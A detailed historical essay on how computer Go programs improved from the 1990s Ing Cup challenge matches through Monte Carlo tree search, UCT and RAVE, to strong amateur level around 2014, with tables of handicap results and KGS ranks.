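The best record of programs' strength in the 1990s comes from the challenge matches that followed the Ing Cup. A Taiwanese foundation offered prizes for beating young human players, starting at a handicap of 17 stones. The program that won the tournament played three of them, usually strong amateurs in their early teens, and won the prize if it took two of the three games. The prize at the next lower handicap then became available. The largest prize, 40 million Taiwanese dollars (about US$1.6 million), was for beating a top professional in an even match.

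The table follows Wedd's record on computer-go.info. The last column subtracts the handicap from the opponents' rank, where that is known.

| Year | Program | Handicap stones | Program's wins–losses | Level tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Goliath | 17 | 0–1 | 12 kyu |
| 1991 | Goliath | 17 | 3–0 | 13 kyu |
| 1991 | Goliath | 15 | 0–3 | 11 kyu |
| 1993 | Handtalk | 15 | 1–2 | 13 kyu |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | 15 | 0–3 | unknown |
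| 1995 | Handtalk | 15 | 2–1 | 10 kyu |
| 1995 | Handtalk | 13 | 2–1 | 8 kyu |
| 1996 | Handtalk | 11 | 0–3 | unknown |
| 1997 | Handtalk | 11 | 2–1 | 6 kyu |
| 1998 | Many Faces | 9 | 0–3 | 4 kyu |
| 1999 | Go4++ | 9 | 0–3 | 4 kyu |
| 2000 | Wulu | 9 | 0–3 | unknown |

Grace estimates that programs improved by slightly under one stone per year. The winning handicap fell from 17 stones in 1991 to 11 in 1997, an average of one stone per year. Including the three later failures at nine stones lowers the average to two-thirds of a stone per year, although a program able to win with ten stones would also have failed, because there was no prize at ten.

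The record went from 17 stones to 13 in 1995, then did not change for the last three years. Much of the 1995 jump was due to the contest rules. Nobody could try for the 13-stone prize until a program had won at 15, so any progress since 1991 did not show until Handtalk won at 15 stones and immediately challenged at 13. According to a tournament report on computer-go.info, Handtalk seemed to be doing very well in its first three games when a reporter stepped on the main power cord and shut down all the computers. The players restarted the games, and Handtalk won two of the three.

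The opponents also changed from year to year. In 1993 they were 12-year-olds ranked 3 dan, and in 1995 they were youth champions aged nine and ten, whom Wedd puts at about 6 dan. If he overrates these children by three ranks, the 13-stone match tested for a strength of 11 kyu instead of 8 kyu. With only three games at each handicap, luck also mattered.

Nobody won the nine-stone prize, and the foundation ended the contest in 2000. The organisers had not expected to pay the top prize soon. In 1998, computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* gave programs little prospect of winning an even match for at least ten years. The forecast was correct, and the first such win came eight years after that period ended.

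### Other estimates of strength

Evidence of playing strength before the Ing matches consists of little more than informed opinion. Grace plots two sets of rough estimates, one by Fotland and one from Sensei's Library, a wiki written by Go players. Her overall rate of improvement, about one stone per year since the 1980s, depends on these estimates for the early years. Fotland himself considers these early estimates poor.

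Programs held quite different ranks. In early 1993, Many Faces was 13 kyu in the United States. According to Smart Games' *The Many Faces of Go, Version 12*, it later earned a 6 kyu diploma from the Nihon Ki-in. Handtalk received a Japanese 3 kyu diploma for its wins against humans. The ranks differed partly because national scales did, with Japanese and American kyu ranks somewhat easier to get than European ones.

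How well the opponent knew the program made a much bigger difference. Müller beat Many Faces after giving it 29 stones, which corresponds to a level of 24 kyu for the program, close to a novice. The professional Janice Kim beat Handtalk the same summer after giving it more than twenty stones. Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu, gave a commercial version of Handtalk 17 stones that year and won, which corresponds to 22 kyu for the program. A few months earlier, the Ing match had tested Handtalk at 6 kyu, and Handtalk had won.

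Gailly's copy of Handtalk may have been weaker than the tournament version, but Wedd thinks practice mattered more. Gailly had spent many games looking for the program's weaknesses, and Wedd estimates that such practice can be worth nine stones or more. The programs tended to repeat their mistakes, so an opponent who had found one could set up the same situation again. The young players in the Ing matches had little or no practice against the programs beforehand.

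The Ing results therefore show how a program performed against a strong player who didn't know it, and they probably overstate its strength against regular opponents. Many later programs got their ranks on KGS, where people could play the same program repeatedly, so comparing those ranks with the Ing results may understate how much programs improved.

There is little evidence of playing strength from 2001 to 2005. Many Faces won two public games with a 15-stone handicap against players of about 6 dan, an easier test than the one Handtalk had passed in 1997. Go++ did better in 2003, when it beat Gailly with nine stones; in 1998 he had beaten an earlier version that had 20 stones. These results suggest a large improvement against an opponent who knew the program, but the comparison rests on one game from each year.

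### Why faster computers did little

Processor power continued to double about every two years. On computer-go.info, Wedd observes that from about 2000 to 2006 this had little effect on Go programs, while chess programs used it to search deeper. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* agrees and adds that Go programs' progress had slowed by 2006. Neither source gives measurements, but the observation is plausible given how the Go programs were designed.

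A computer whose speed doubles every two years is eight times as fast after six years. With perfect move ordering, searching one move further ahead takes about six times as much work in chess and 16 times as much in Go, so that speedup is enough for one more move in chess but not in Go. Without good ordering, one more move in Go takes up to 250 times as much work, a speedup that would take about 16 years. The programs of this period searched the whole board only two or three moves deep, according to Bouzy's *MCTS for Computer Go*.

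A Go program could use the speed to consider more candidate moves instead, but this made mistakes in the evaluation more dangerous. If a program badly overrates one move in a hundred, it has a 5% chance of overrating at least one of five candidates, and a 39% chance with 50 candidates. It is then likely to play the overrated move, because the error gives that move the highest score. Fotland limited Many Faces to reasonable-looking candidates for this reason.

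Much of the rest of the program did not benefit from faster computers. A rule that miscounted a group's eyes gave the same wrong answer at any speed. The local searches for captures and connections could go deeper, which presumably helped a little, but a deeper search of one eye space still missed threats that involved two eye spaces.

Bouzy and Cazenave considered a way to evaluate positions that needs almost no Go knowledge. It counts each player's stones and the empty points that touch only that player's stones. This works once every area has been filled in so far that nobody can dispute who owns it. Reaching that point on the full board takes about 720 moves, compared with about 250 in a human game, and no search could examine all the possible continuations to that depth.

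## 2006–2009: Monte Carlo tree search

A program cannot search every line of play to the end of a Go game, but it can sample some of them. In a playout, the program starts from a given position and picks moves for both players more or less at random until the game is over and the score is easy to count. A single playout reveals almost nothing about the position, but averaging the results of a few thousand gives a usable estimate of who is ahead.

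The physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote the first Go program that worked this way, Gobble, and described it in *Monte Carlo Go* (1993). Gobble kept a list of moves for each player, sorted by the average result of the random games in which that player had made them. In each new game, both players took moves from the top of their lists down, with random changes of order that became rarer as the search went on. Brügmann borrowed this from simulated annealing, a method modelled on the slow cooling of metal. With no Go knowledge beyond the rules, Gobble reached about 25 kyu on the 9×9 board, slightly better than a novice.

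About ten years later, Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter built the first competitive programs of this type, according to *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011). Their programs ran many playouts for each candidate move and chose the move with the best average result. The only Go knowledge they used was a ban on players filling their own eyes. Without this ban, no group would be safe and a playout could go on almost forever. Bouzy then added playouts to his pattern-based program Indigo, which won bronze medals on the full-size board at the 2004 and 2006 Computer Olympiads.

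### From random games to a search tree

Plain playouts overrate threats that have only one good reply, and running more of them makes the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Suppose Black threatens to capture a large group, and White has exactly one reply that saves it. If White picks at random among 50 legal moves, White finds that reply in only 2% of the playouts. The threat therefore scores highly, although any decent opponent would answer it.

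Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone dealt with this by storing the first moves of its playouts in a tree. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) describes how the program recorded the results of all the playouts that passed through each stored position. On the 9×9 board, after 81 playouts through a position, one per point, the program started to favour the moves that had done better for the player to move. In the example, White's saving reply soon has much better results than the other 49 moves. White then plays it in more and more of the playouts, and the average result for Black's threat falls.

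This is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It repeats four steps, thousands of times per move:

1. Selection: from the current position, the program follows the tree downwards, choosing a promising move for each player in turn, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds one new position to the tree.
3. Playout: it plays a fast, partly random game from there to the end.
4. Backup: it adds the result to the record of every position it passed through in the tree.

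When time runs out, the program plays the move with the best record. Most playouts go to good moves, so the tree grows far deeper below them than below bad ones.

Coulom's hardest problem was how to value a position from the results of the moves that follow it. An average is too pessimistic, since it includes playouts that went through bad moves. The best move's value is too optimistic, since the move with the highest value after a few playouts is often just the luckiest. Coulom tested both on 1,500 positions by comparing each estimate with a later one based on twice as many playouts. After 128 playouts, the average was about 3 points too low and the maximum 37 points too high. After 262,144 playouts, both were within a point. Crazy Stone used a mixture that moved from the average towards the maximum as playouts accumulated.

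### The UCT rule

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a simpler rule for the selection step in the same year. They started from a standard problem in statistics, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to use the machine that has paid best so far, but another one may be better and have had bad luck. Their method, Upper Confidence Bounds on Trees (UCT), treats every position in the tree as such a problem, with one machine for each legal move. The program chooses the move with the highest value of

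w/n + c √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of playouts that have gone through the move, w is how many of them the player to move won, and N is the number of playouts through the position as a whole. The first term is the win rate. The second is a bonus for moves with few playouts, and the constant c sets its size.

Here is one selection among three moves after 100 playouts, with c = 1.

| Move | Playouts | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
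|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries C, although C has the worst record, because ten playouts are too few to rule it out. If C loses the next four playouts, its total drops to 0.86 and the program switches to B. With c = 0.2, the bonuses would be much smaller and the program would have chosen A instead.

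With UCT, a plain average is good enough for the backup step because the best move eventually receives nearly all the playouts and dominates the average. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, including Kocsis and Szepesvári, note in their 2012 survey *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* that the values converge to the correct minimax values if c is large enough, but that this may take a very long time.

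MoGo was the first Go program to use UCT. According to computer-go.info, it began as a project of Yizao Wang, an intern at the French research institute INRIA, who worked with Sylvain Gelly, Rémi Munos and Olivier Teytaud. Its strength depended heavily on the size of UCT's exploration bonus. Wang and Gelly's *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* (2007) reports that an early version won about 40% of its games against GNU Go with the normal bonus, 3% with a bonus one-twentieth as large, and 20% with one six times as large.

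### Evaluation without rules, and a use for more processors

MCTS needs no hand-written evaluation because it scores only finished games, which takes little more than counting. Older programs had to determine whether each group was alive before they could evaluate a position. MCTS skips this step. If White captures a doubtful black group in 70% of the playouts, the group counts as dead in 70% of the results and alive in the rest.

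The estimates are noisy, but playouts are fast. Gelly and Silver (2007) reported in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* that an ordinary 3.4 GHz processor could run about 6,000 random playouts per second from the start of a 9×9 game. With 1,000 playouts, the typical error from chance is 1.6 percentage points, and quadrupling the number of playouts halves it.

Errors of judgement are harder to remove. Coulom found that most of Crazy Stone's losses to GNU Go came from tactics that were too deep for it, such as ladders, long chases in which every move has to be right. Random players almost never play a ladder correctly, so the playouts give misleading results until the tree reaches the end of the chase. GNU Go read ladders easily with its local searches. Crazy Stone's wins came from better whole-board evaluation, which the older programs lacked.

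MoGo also differed from the first Crazy Stone by averaging wins and losses, counted as 1 and 0, instead of scores. Wang and Gelly found this much more robust. A program that maximises its chance of winning gives up points for safety when it is ahead and takes risks when it is behind.

Extra computing power makes MCTS stronger because more playouts reduce noise and deepen the tree. With purely random playouts, MoGo won 26% of its games against GNU Go at five seconds per move and 52% at a minute per move. MCTS is also easy to run on many processors, since each can run its own playouts and add the results to a shared tree. Wang and Gelly found that four processors raised MoGo's rating by 100 points on CGOS, the server for Go programs. Alpha-beta is hard to divide this way because its cut-offs depend on results from other branches, though Deep Blue did run it on many processors.

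Computers in a cluster don't share memory, so each one grows its own tree, and they regularly average their results for the positions near the top. This works less well than a single processor as powerful as the whole cluster would. Gelly and colleagues explain that playouts running at the same time can't be guided by one another's results. In the extreme case, with one processor for every playout, there would be no tree, only random sampling.

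### Playouts guided by patterns

The basic method was much weaker on larger boards. Coulom wrote in 2006 that a search of the whole 19×19 board did not seem reasonable. With 70,000 playouts per move, MoGo won 80% of its games against GNU Go on 9×9 but only 27% on 13×13. Its developers raised the 13×13 figure to 56% by restricting the tree to moves near the groups in play. A 19×19 board has more than four times as many points as a 9×9 board, so the playouts are longer and noisier, and the program has to spread them over many more moves.

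One remedy was to make the playouts more realistic. MoGo's playouts followed four rules, in this order:

- If the opponent's last move left one of the player's strings with a single liberty, save it if possible.
- Otherwise, look at the eight points around the last move for one that fits a small pattern, for example a move that cuts two enemy strings apart.
- Otherwise, capture something if possible.
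- Otherwise, play at random.

The patterns cover only three by three points, much smaller than those in The Many Faces of Go, and nobody expected them to find the best move. They make each player answer the other, so the playouts contain plausible local fights instead of scattered stones. In Wang and Gelly's test on 9×9, the rules raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go from 41% to 80%. The playouts became less accurate when the program looked for the patterns all over the board instead of around the last move.

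A stronger player doesn't necessarily produce better playouts. Gelly and Silver had a program that had learned to play by itself and beat MoGo's four playout rules in more than 90% of games. They used it, with some added randomness, to choose the moves in MoGo's playouts. At 5,000 playouts per move, MoGo then won 9% of its games against an easy setting of GNU Go, the same as with purely random playouts and far below the 49% it won with the four rules. The learned player was also almost thirty times slower, but that can't explain the result, since the number of playouts was equal. Gelly and Silver suggest that each way of playing has its own bias. If Black and White make mistakes of equal size, the errors cancel out, but a strong player that consistently misplays one kind of position skews every playout in the same direction.

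Coulom took a third approach, having a program learn its patterns from human games. His *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007) treats each human move as a win for the chosen pattern over the patterns of all the other legal moves, and gives every pattern an Elo rating based on these results. After learning from only 652 games, the program predicted 34.9% of expert moves. Crazy Stone used the patterns in its playouts and to narrow its search, starting with the most likely moves at each position and adding others as playouts accumulated. With these patterns, a Monte Carlo program reached the level of the strongest older programs on the full-size board.

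### RAVE: learning from moves played later

UCT on its own learns slowly because it keeps a separate record for every move in every position. With 361 legal moves, it needs 361 playouts to try each once, and about 130,000 to try every reply to each.

Rapid action value estimation (RAVE) gets more information out of each playout. It judges a move by all the playouts in which the same player made it at any point, not only those that began with it. This is Brügmann's old idea, and it often works in Go because a valuable point tends to stay valuable for a while. Gelly and colleagues give an example in which Black lost the only playout that began with a certain move, but won seven of the nine in which Black played it at any point. UCT would value the move at 0 out of 1, and RAVE at 7 out of 9.

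The estimate arrives fast but can be badly wrong. In a local fight, a move that wins a group now may be worthless two turns later. MoGo therefore mixed the two estimates and gave RAVE the weight

β = √(k / (3N + k))

where N is again the number of playouts through the position. With k = 1,000, RAVE has 88% of the weight after 100 playouts, half after 1,000 and 18% after 10,000. Gelly and Silver got their best results with k at 1,000 or more, so the rough estimate was more useful than the exact one until well over a thousand playouts had passed through a position. Most positions in a tree never get that many.

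A third, smaller addition gave each move a starting value when its position entered the tree. The best values came from the learned player that had done badly in the playouts, and they helped about as much as 50 playouts with RAVE. A wrong starting value did little lasting harm, because playout results soon outweighed it.

The table shows win rates from Gelly and Silver's 2007 paper for MoGo against GNU Go on the 9×9 board, with 3,000 playouts per move. The last column converts these rates to Elo.

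| Version of MoGo | Games won | Elo compared with GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| UCT with random playouts | 1.8% | −691 |
| With pattern-guided playouts | 23.9% | −201 |
| With patterns and RAVE | 60.5% | +74 |
| With patterns, RAVE and starting values | 69% | +139 |

Patterns added about 490 points, RAVE 275 and the starting values 65. The benefit of patterns probably shrinks as the number of playouts grows. Patterns added about 300 points in Wang and Gelly's test with 70,000 playouts, though that test used a different version of GNU Go.

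Gelly and Silver ran these comparisons only on the 9×9 board. They expected all three additions to matter more on larger boards, and one later result fits that. A better formula for the weight of RAVE gained MoGo 80 Elo points on 9×9 and more than 100 on 19×19. Gelly and Silver also found that the best value of c was zero once MoGo had RAVE, which means that the strongest MoGo of 2007 owed less to the UCT formula than its reputation suggests. RAVE keeps updating the estimates of moves that the program hasn't selected, so MoGo had little need for a bonus to make it try them.

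### Professional level on the small board

On 9×9 boards, MCTS programs became the strongest almost at once. Crazy Stone won the gold medal at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, although in Coulom's tests it won only 25% to 36% of its games against GNU Go, depending on the time limit. MoGo led the CGOS rating list from August 2006. Its version with purely random playouts was rated 1,647, below GNU Go's fixed 1,800. By 2007, MoGo and Crazy Stone were both rated about 2,500, which implies a 98% win rate against GNU Go. The top ratings rose by only about 200 more points by 2009.

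MoGo beat two 5 dan professionals at 9×9: Guo Juan in a fast game in 2007, and Catalin Taranu in a slower one in Paris in March 2008. In 2009 another program, Fuego, beat the 9 dan professional Zhou Junxun in an even game. These were single wins rather than matches, but the best programs had been far from this level three years earlier.

### MoGo against Kim Myungwan

Programs took longer to succeed on the full-size board. In Paris, MoGo also played a 19×19 game with nine handicap stones and failed to win. According to computer-go.info, its cluster of 32 eight-core computers stopped working during the game, and MoGo had to finish on a single four-core machine.

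The next attempt came on 7 August 2008 at the US Go Congress in Portland, Oregon, against Kim Myungwan, an 8 dan professional. MoGo again received nine stones, and this time it won by 1.5 points. The American Go E-Journal (2008) reported that it ran on a borrowed European supercomputer, using 800 processors at 4.7 GHz with a combined speed of 15 teraflops (trillion calculations per second). According to a press release on PRNewswire, the machine, the Dutch national supercomputer Huygens, had 3,328 processor cores and a peak speed of 60 teraflops, so MoGo used about a quarter of it, and the "processors" were cores.

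Thinking time also mattered. The game against Kim was a one-hour game, whereas in faster games beforehand Kim had won when giving nine stones and eleven, and lost only when giving twelve. Kim noticed that MoGo, once ahead, gave up stones to play safe and did not try to win by more, as one would expect from a program that counts only wins and losses.

Kim put MoGo's strength at "two or maybe three dan", but the result supports a lower figure. By Wedd's equivalences, an 8 dan professional is a little stronger than an amateur 8 dan, and a player nine stones weaker is about 1 kyu. One game is also weak evidence, since at the Elo values KGS uses for a rank, a 3 kyu program would have had a 7% to 15% chance of winning it.

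Other wins followed, and together they are more convincing. The last column of this table subtracts the handicap from the opponent's rank, as for the Ing matches.

| Year | Program | Opponent | Handicap stones | Level tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan professional | 9 | 1 kyu |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan professional | 8 | 2 kyu |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan professional | 7 | 1 kyu |
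| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan professional | 7 | 2 dan |
| 2009 | MoGo | a 1 dan professional | 6 | 1 kyu |

The table lists only wins, so it makes the programs look stronger than they were. But these results are probably less inflated than those of the 1990s. Wedd writes on computer-go.info that his warning about people who learn to exploit a program's weaknesses has been less relevant since 2008.

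The older programs remained competitive for a while. At the same congress in Portland, seven programs, not including MoGo, played a tournament on ordinary computers in a university lab. GNU Go finished first with 11 wins in 12 games, one win ahead of Many Faces.

### How many stones in three years

KGS ranks give the best measure of the gain. Gelly and colleagues put the strongest older programs at 6 kyu, while Gelly and Silver put them at 5 kyu. MoGo reached 2 kyu in 2007. Zen, a newer program that combined RAVE with more Go knowledge, became the first to hold a dan rank, and by the end of 2009 the best programs were ranked about 1 or 2 dan. Programs therefore gained between five and seven stones from 2006 to 2009, or about two stones per year. That is twice Grace's long-run average of one stone per year, and three times the two-thirds of a stone that the full Ing record suggests.

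David Doshay, the programmer who had suggested the match with Kim, said afterwards that programs had improved by nine stones in a year. That seems too high. Even if Kim was right that MoGo played at two or three dan, it was only three or four ranks above its 2007 KGS rank, and it was running on a supercomputer.

Programs improved fastest at first. They gained three or four ranks between 2006 and 2007, when MoGo reached 2 kyu, and two or three more over the following two years. Gelly and Silver also describe the KGS record as an initial jump followed by gains of more than one rank per year. The slowdown is even clearer in the 9×9 ratings, which rose 700 points in roughly the first year and about 200 over the next two.

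The jump in playing strength came some time after MCTS appeared. In the first half of 2006, Crazy Stone was still losing most of its games to GNU Go, and on the full-size board the new programs were at first no stronger than the old ones. They improved over the next year or so, as Coulom and the MoGo team added patterns and RAVE. This series of improvements looks like a sudden jump only when results are compared year by year.

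Programs gained 1 to 1.5 stones per year after 2007, clearly faster than between 1997 and 2006. This was hardly faster than Grace's average, but that average covers three decades, and progress had slowed badly by 2006. Handtalk won at a level of about 6 kyu in 1997, and the best older programs held about the same rank on KGS nine years later. The Ing matches overstated Handtalk's strength, so programs had probably improved somewhat in between, but by much less than one stone per year.

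Part of the jump may therefore have been catching up. If programs had gained one stone per year from 6 kyu in 1997, they would have reached 7 dan by 2009, but the best were still at 1 or 2 dan. There is also reason to expect a lasting increase in the rate of improvement, even without new ideas. Faster computers had done little for the older programs, but Wedd notes on computer-go.info that UCT made extra processing power useful again, so programs could now improve through better hardware alone.

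## 2009–2014: strong amateur level and a slowdown

At the end of 2009, the best Go programs were ranked 1 or 2 dan on KGS. For the next five years, the leading programs all used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), with more Go knowledge in the playouts, better tuning and more processors. These improvements brought them to 6 dan by March 2012. Progress then nearly stopped, with top professionals still about four stones ahead.

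Four programs account for most of the recorded results from this period. Zen and Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone were commercial and usually the strongest. Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly wrote Pachi, which was open source. Gailly had beaten Handtalk in 1998 despite giving it a very large handicap. Fuego, also open source, came from the University of Alberta.

### Ranks on KGS

Zen was the first program to hold 1 dan, 2 dan and then, in August 2010, 3 dan for 20 games in a row, according to the forum thread *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* (2010). Ten months later, two programs reached 5 dan. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a Go player posting as yoyoma reported that Crazy Stone fell back to 4 dan after a few days, while Zen stayed at 5 dan. This version of Zen ran on six networked PCs with 26 cores in total and played at 15 seconds per move. Its operators estimated its strength at only 4 dan in longer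 games.

| Date | Program | KGS rank |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Zen | 3 dan |
| June 2011 | Zen, fast games | 5 dan |
| January 2012 | Zen, slower games | 5 dan |
| January 2012 | Crazy Stone | 5 dan |
| March 2012 | Zen, fast games | 6 dan |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | 6 dan |
| January 2016 | Zen | 7 dan |

Pachi ranked lower, at 1 dan on a single PC and 3 dan on a cluster of 64 machines, according to *PACHI* (Baudiš and Gailly, 2012). With that cluster it could beat Zen in tournaments. In August 2011 it finished first, ahead of Zen and Fuego, using 1,408 cores against Zen's 8 and Fuego's 12 (*Seventy-fourth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, 2011). Zen was better over a whole season, winning the annual KGS championship for programs every year from 2011 to 2017 (*Computer Go Tournaments on KGS*).

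Grace plotted Zen's KGS rank from 2009 to 2013 and found a gain of close to one dan per year. She found that Go programs as a whole improved by about one stone per year over three decades, and she got roughly the same rate from a separate list of when programs first held each KGS rank. Progress looks faster in the table above, which has three ranks between August 2010 and March 2012, but the table mixes accounts that played at different speeds and on different computers. According to yoyoma, Zen had been 3 dan in fast games less than two years before June 2011, so its climb from 3 to 6 dan in those games took between two and three years, or a little over one rank per year.

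Zen took 46 months to rise from 6 to 7 dan, which it reached on 28 January 2016. According to *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), that version reportedly owed its new rank to a neural network. Crazy Stone took 26 months to rise from 5 to 6 dan. Grace's data end in 2013, so her average for Zen mostly describes the years when it improved quickly.

### Four stones against professionals

Results against professionals followed much the same course. In 2008, the smallest handicap with which a program had beaten a professional on the full-size board was seven stones. According to the list on computer-go.info, this record fell to six stones in 2009, five in August 2011 and four in March 2012, then stayed at four until AlphaGo won without a handicap in October 2015.

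The first four-stone win was also one of the most convincing. Zen, running on four PCs with 22 cores, beat the 9 dan professional Takemiya Masaki twice on the same day, first with a five-stone handicap and then with four. Each player had three hours, so time pressure does not explain Takemiya's losses.

From 2013 the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo held an annual match, the Densei-sen, between a 9 dan professional and the two best programs from its tournament. Ishida Yoshio in 2013 and Yoda Norimoto in 2014 each gave four stones to both Crazy Stone and Zen. In both years Crazy Stone won by 2.5 points and Zen resigned (*Densei matches*). A player of about 5 dan would be expected to win half of such games against a 9 dan professional, as the two programs together did each year.

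Here are all the four-stone games on computer-go.info between professionals and either Zen or Crazy Stone. (The table omits two losses in July 2013, one at four stones and one at five, because the list names four programs for that event without matching them to games.)

| Year | Programs' wins | Programs' losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 6 | 2 |
| 2013 | 1 | 1 |
| 2014 | 1 | 1 |
| 2015 | 1 | 4 |

The apparent decline means little because there were so few games and the opponents ranged from 1 dan to 9 dan professional. But if the programs had kept gaining a stone per year after 2012, they would have been three stones stronger by 2015. Using KGS's Elo value for one rank, a player three stones too strong for the handicap wins 98% of the time. One win in five games is hard to reconcile with that rate of improvement.

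Even games against amateurs support the same conclusion. John Tromp, a 2 dan who had bet $1,000 on the outcome, beat The Many Faces of Go 4–0 in December 2010. He lost a rematch to Zen 3–1 in January 2012. That loss is consistent with rapid progress, but Zen was also a better program than The Many Faces of Go. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan, then beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015, with an hour per player.

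Crazy Stone's extra rank in March 2014 suggests that progress slowed rather than stopped completely, but there is quite a good case that Zen stopped improving. KGS displays only whole ranks, so a program can improve by almost a full rank without any visible change. Between March 2012 and January 2016, the top program could have gained anywhere from nothing to just under one rank, or at most about a quarter of a rank per year, without reaching 7 dan. CGOS, the server where programs play one another, might have shown whether it improved, but the server was down from 2012 to 2015. KGS ranks are also unreliable at this level because there are few 7 dans for a program to play.

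Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who had all worked on Fuego, wrote in *Go-bot, go* (2014) that progress had been slower "over the past few years". They rated programs as equal to the best professionals on the 9×9 board and to strong amateurs on the full-size board. An increase in the Elo value of a stone at higher ranks doesn't explain the slowdown, at least under KGS's formula, which gives every rank from 2 dan up the same 226 points.

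### What more playouts bought

MCTS had made faster computers useful again, so hardware alone should have kept the programs improving. How much faster hardware helped depends on how much stronger a program gets when it doubles its playouts per move.

In 2008, Don Dailey ran an early large test on the 9×9 board with MoGo and a much weaker program called FatMan. He started MoGo at 64 playouts per move and FatMan at 1,024, which made them about equal, and then repeatedly doubled both. By Grace's reading, each doubling added about 100 Elo points, and the gains shrank as the playout counts grew.

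Baudiš and Gailly did the same on the full-size board, in much longer games. Pachi always played Fuego at 550,000 playouts per move, while Pachi's own playouts per move doubled nine times, from 15,625 to 8 million. At the top setting, Pachi took up to two minutes per move, and a game lasted more than nine hours. Pachi gained about 100 points per doubling in the middle of the range, where the two programs had equal resources, and about 50 at the high end, with no sign of a plateau.

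In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2010), MoGo's developers Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues found a steeper decline when they matched MoGo against a copy of itself with half as many playouts. The Elo columns show their win rates converted to Elo.

| Playouts of the weaker copy | Stronger copy's wins, 9×9 | Elo | Stronger copy's wins, 19×19 | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
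| 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

These numbers overstate the improvement, because a program gains more against a copy of itself than against other opponents. When Baudiš and Gailly ran Pachi on two cores instead of one, it gained 380 points against itself and 150 against Fuego. They called the usual practice of reporting only self-play results "rather misleading".

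The gains were even smaller against people. Coulom wrote in the forum thread *Go questions* that he sometimes measured a 100-point improvement in Crazy Stone against other programs and then saw almost no improvement on KGS. Pachi's ranks allow a rough check. The program gained two ranks by going from 8 threads on one PC to 1,408 threads on the cluster, which is about seven and a half doublings. At 226 points per rank, that is about 60 points per doubling. The estimate is loose, since ranks are whole numbers and a cluster wastes some of its power, but it is near the bottom of the range that Baudiš and Gailly measured.

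Gaining one KGS rank requires about five times the computing power if each doubling adds 100 points, and 23 times if it adds 50. If computers double in speed every two years, an otherwise unchanged program gains a rank in four and a half years at the first rate and in nine years at the second. Developers could get a one-time gain by borrowing a cluster. The one rank per year of 2009 to 2012 must therefore have come largely from better programs, and when improvements to the programs became smaller, hardware could not make up the difference.

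Coulom put the gap to professionals at about five stones, or more than 1,000 Elo points. He expected Crazy Stone to lose to them even if it ran a million times faster, and concluded, "We need better algorithms." A millionfold speedup is about twenty doublings, which at a steady 50 points each would add 1,000 points and nearly close the gap, so Coulom evidently expected the gain per doubling against humans to keep shrinking.

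### Errors that more playouts did not correct

Extra playouts reduce the noise in an estimate, but they don't correct a mistake that occurs in every playout unless the search tree grows deep enough to replace the faulty moves. On the full-size board, the tree didn't grow very deep. Baudiš and Gailly measured Pachi's main line of play, the sequence it rated best for both sides, at 14.7 moves on average with 29 minutes for the game. A fight can easily last longer than that, especially if both players repeatedly play elsewhere before returning to it.

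Capturing races were a well-known weakness of Go programs. In a capturing race, two neighbouring groups each lack two eyes, and each player tries to capture the other's group first by filling its liberties. In simple races, the group with more liberties wins, with an adjustment for whose turn it is, so people can solve them by counting. Playouts selected moves without this count, playing some in the race and others elsewhere, and the wrong side often won.

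Bourki and colleagues tested MoGo on two capturing races that they say a beginner could solve. In one, Black has to play in the race at once, and MoGo did so in 32% of its attempts with 1,000 playouts per move. In the other, Black is two liberties ahead and has already won the race, so any further move there is wasted. MoGo correctly played elsewhere every time with 1,000 playouts, but only 58% of the time with 30,000. Presumably Black still lost the race in some of the playouts, so with enough of them an extra move there showed a higher win rate.

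Bourki and colleagues tried two ways of remedying this weakness by adding a separate solver for capturing races to MoGo. The first gave a bonus to moves that the solver considered necessary, which raised the success rate in the first position from 32% to 79% but did not help in the second. The other discarded every playout in which the wrong side won the race. In the second position, this version never found a good move with 30,000 playouts. A playout could agree with the solver about the winner even if Black spent two unnecessary moves on winning, so discarding the others corrected the predicted winner without showing that Black could leave the race alone. No version with a solver won more than half its games against ordinary MoGo.

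Several fights at once are even harder. Huang and Müller illustrate this with a calculation in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*. Suppose White has two groups that are both safe with competent play, and White needs both to win. If each group survives in 60% of the playouts, both survive in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so a program playing Black evaluates a lost position as winning. The problem gets worse as the number of groups increases. If White needs four groups that each survive in 80% of the playouts, White wins only 41% of the playouts.

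In 2010, Fuego played a 9×9 game against the professional Chou Ping-Chiang in Barcelona. Chou considered the game decided at move 12, but Fuego kept estimating its chances at close to 50% for another thirty moves.

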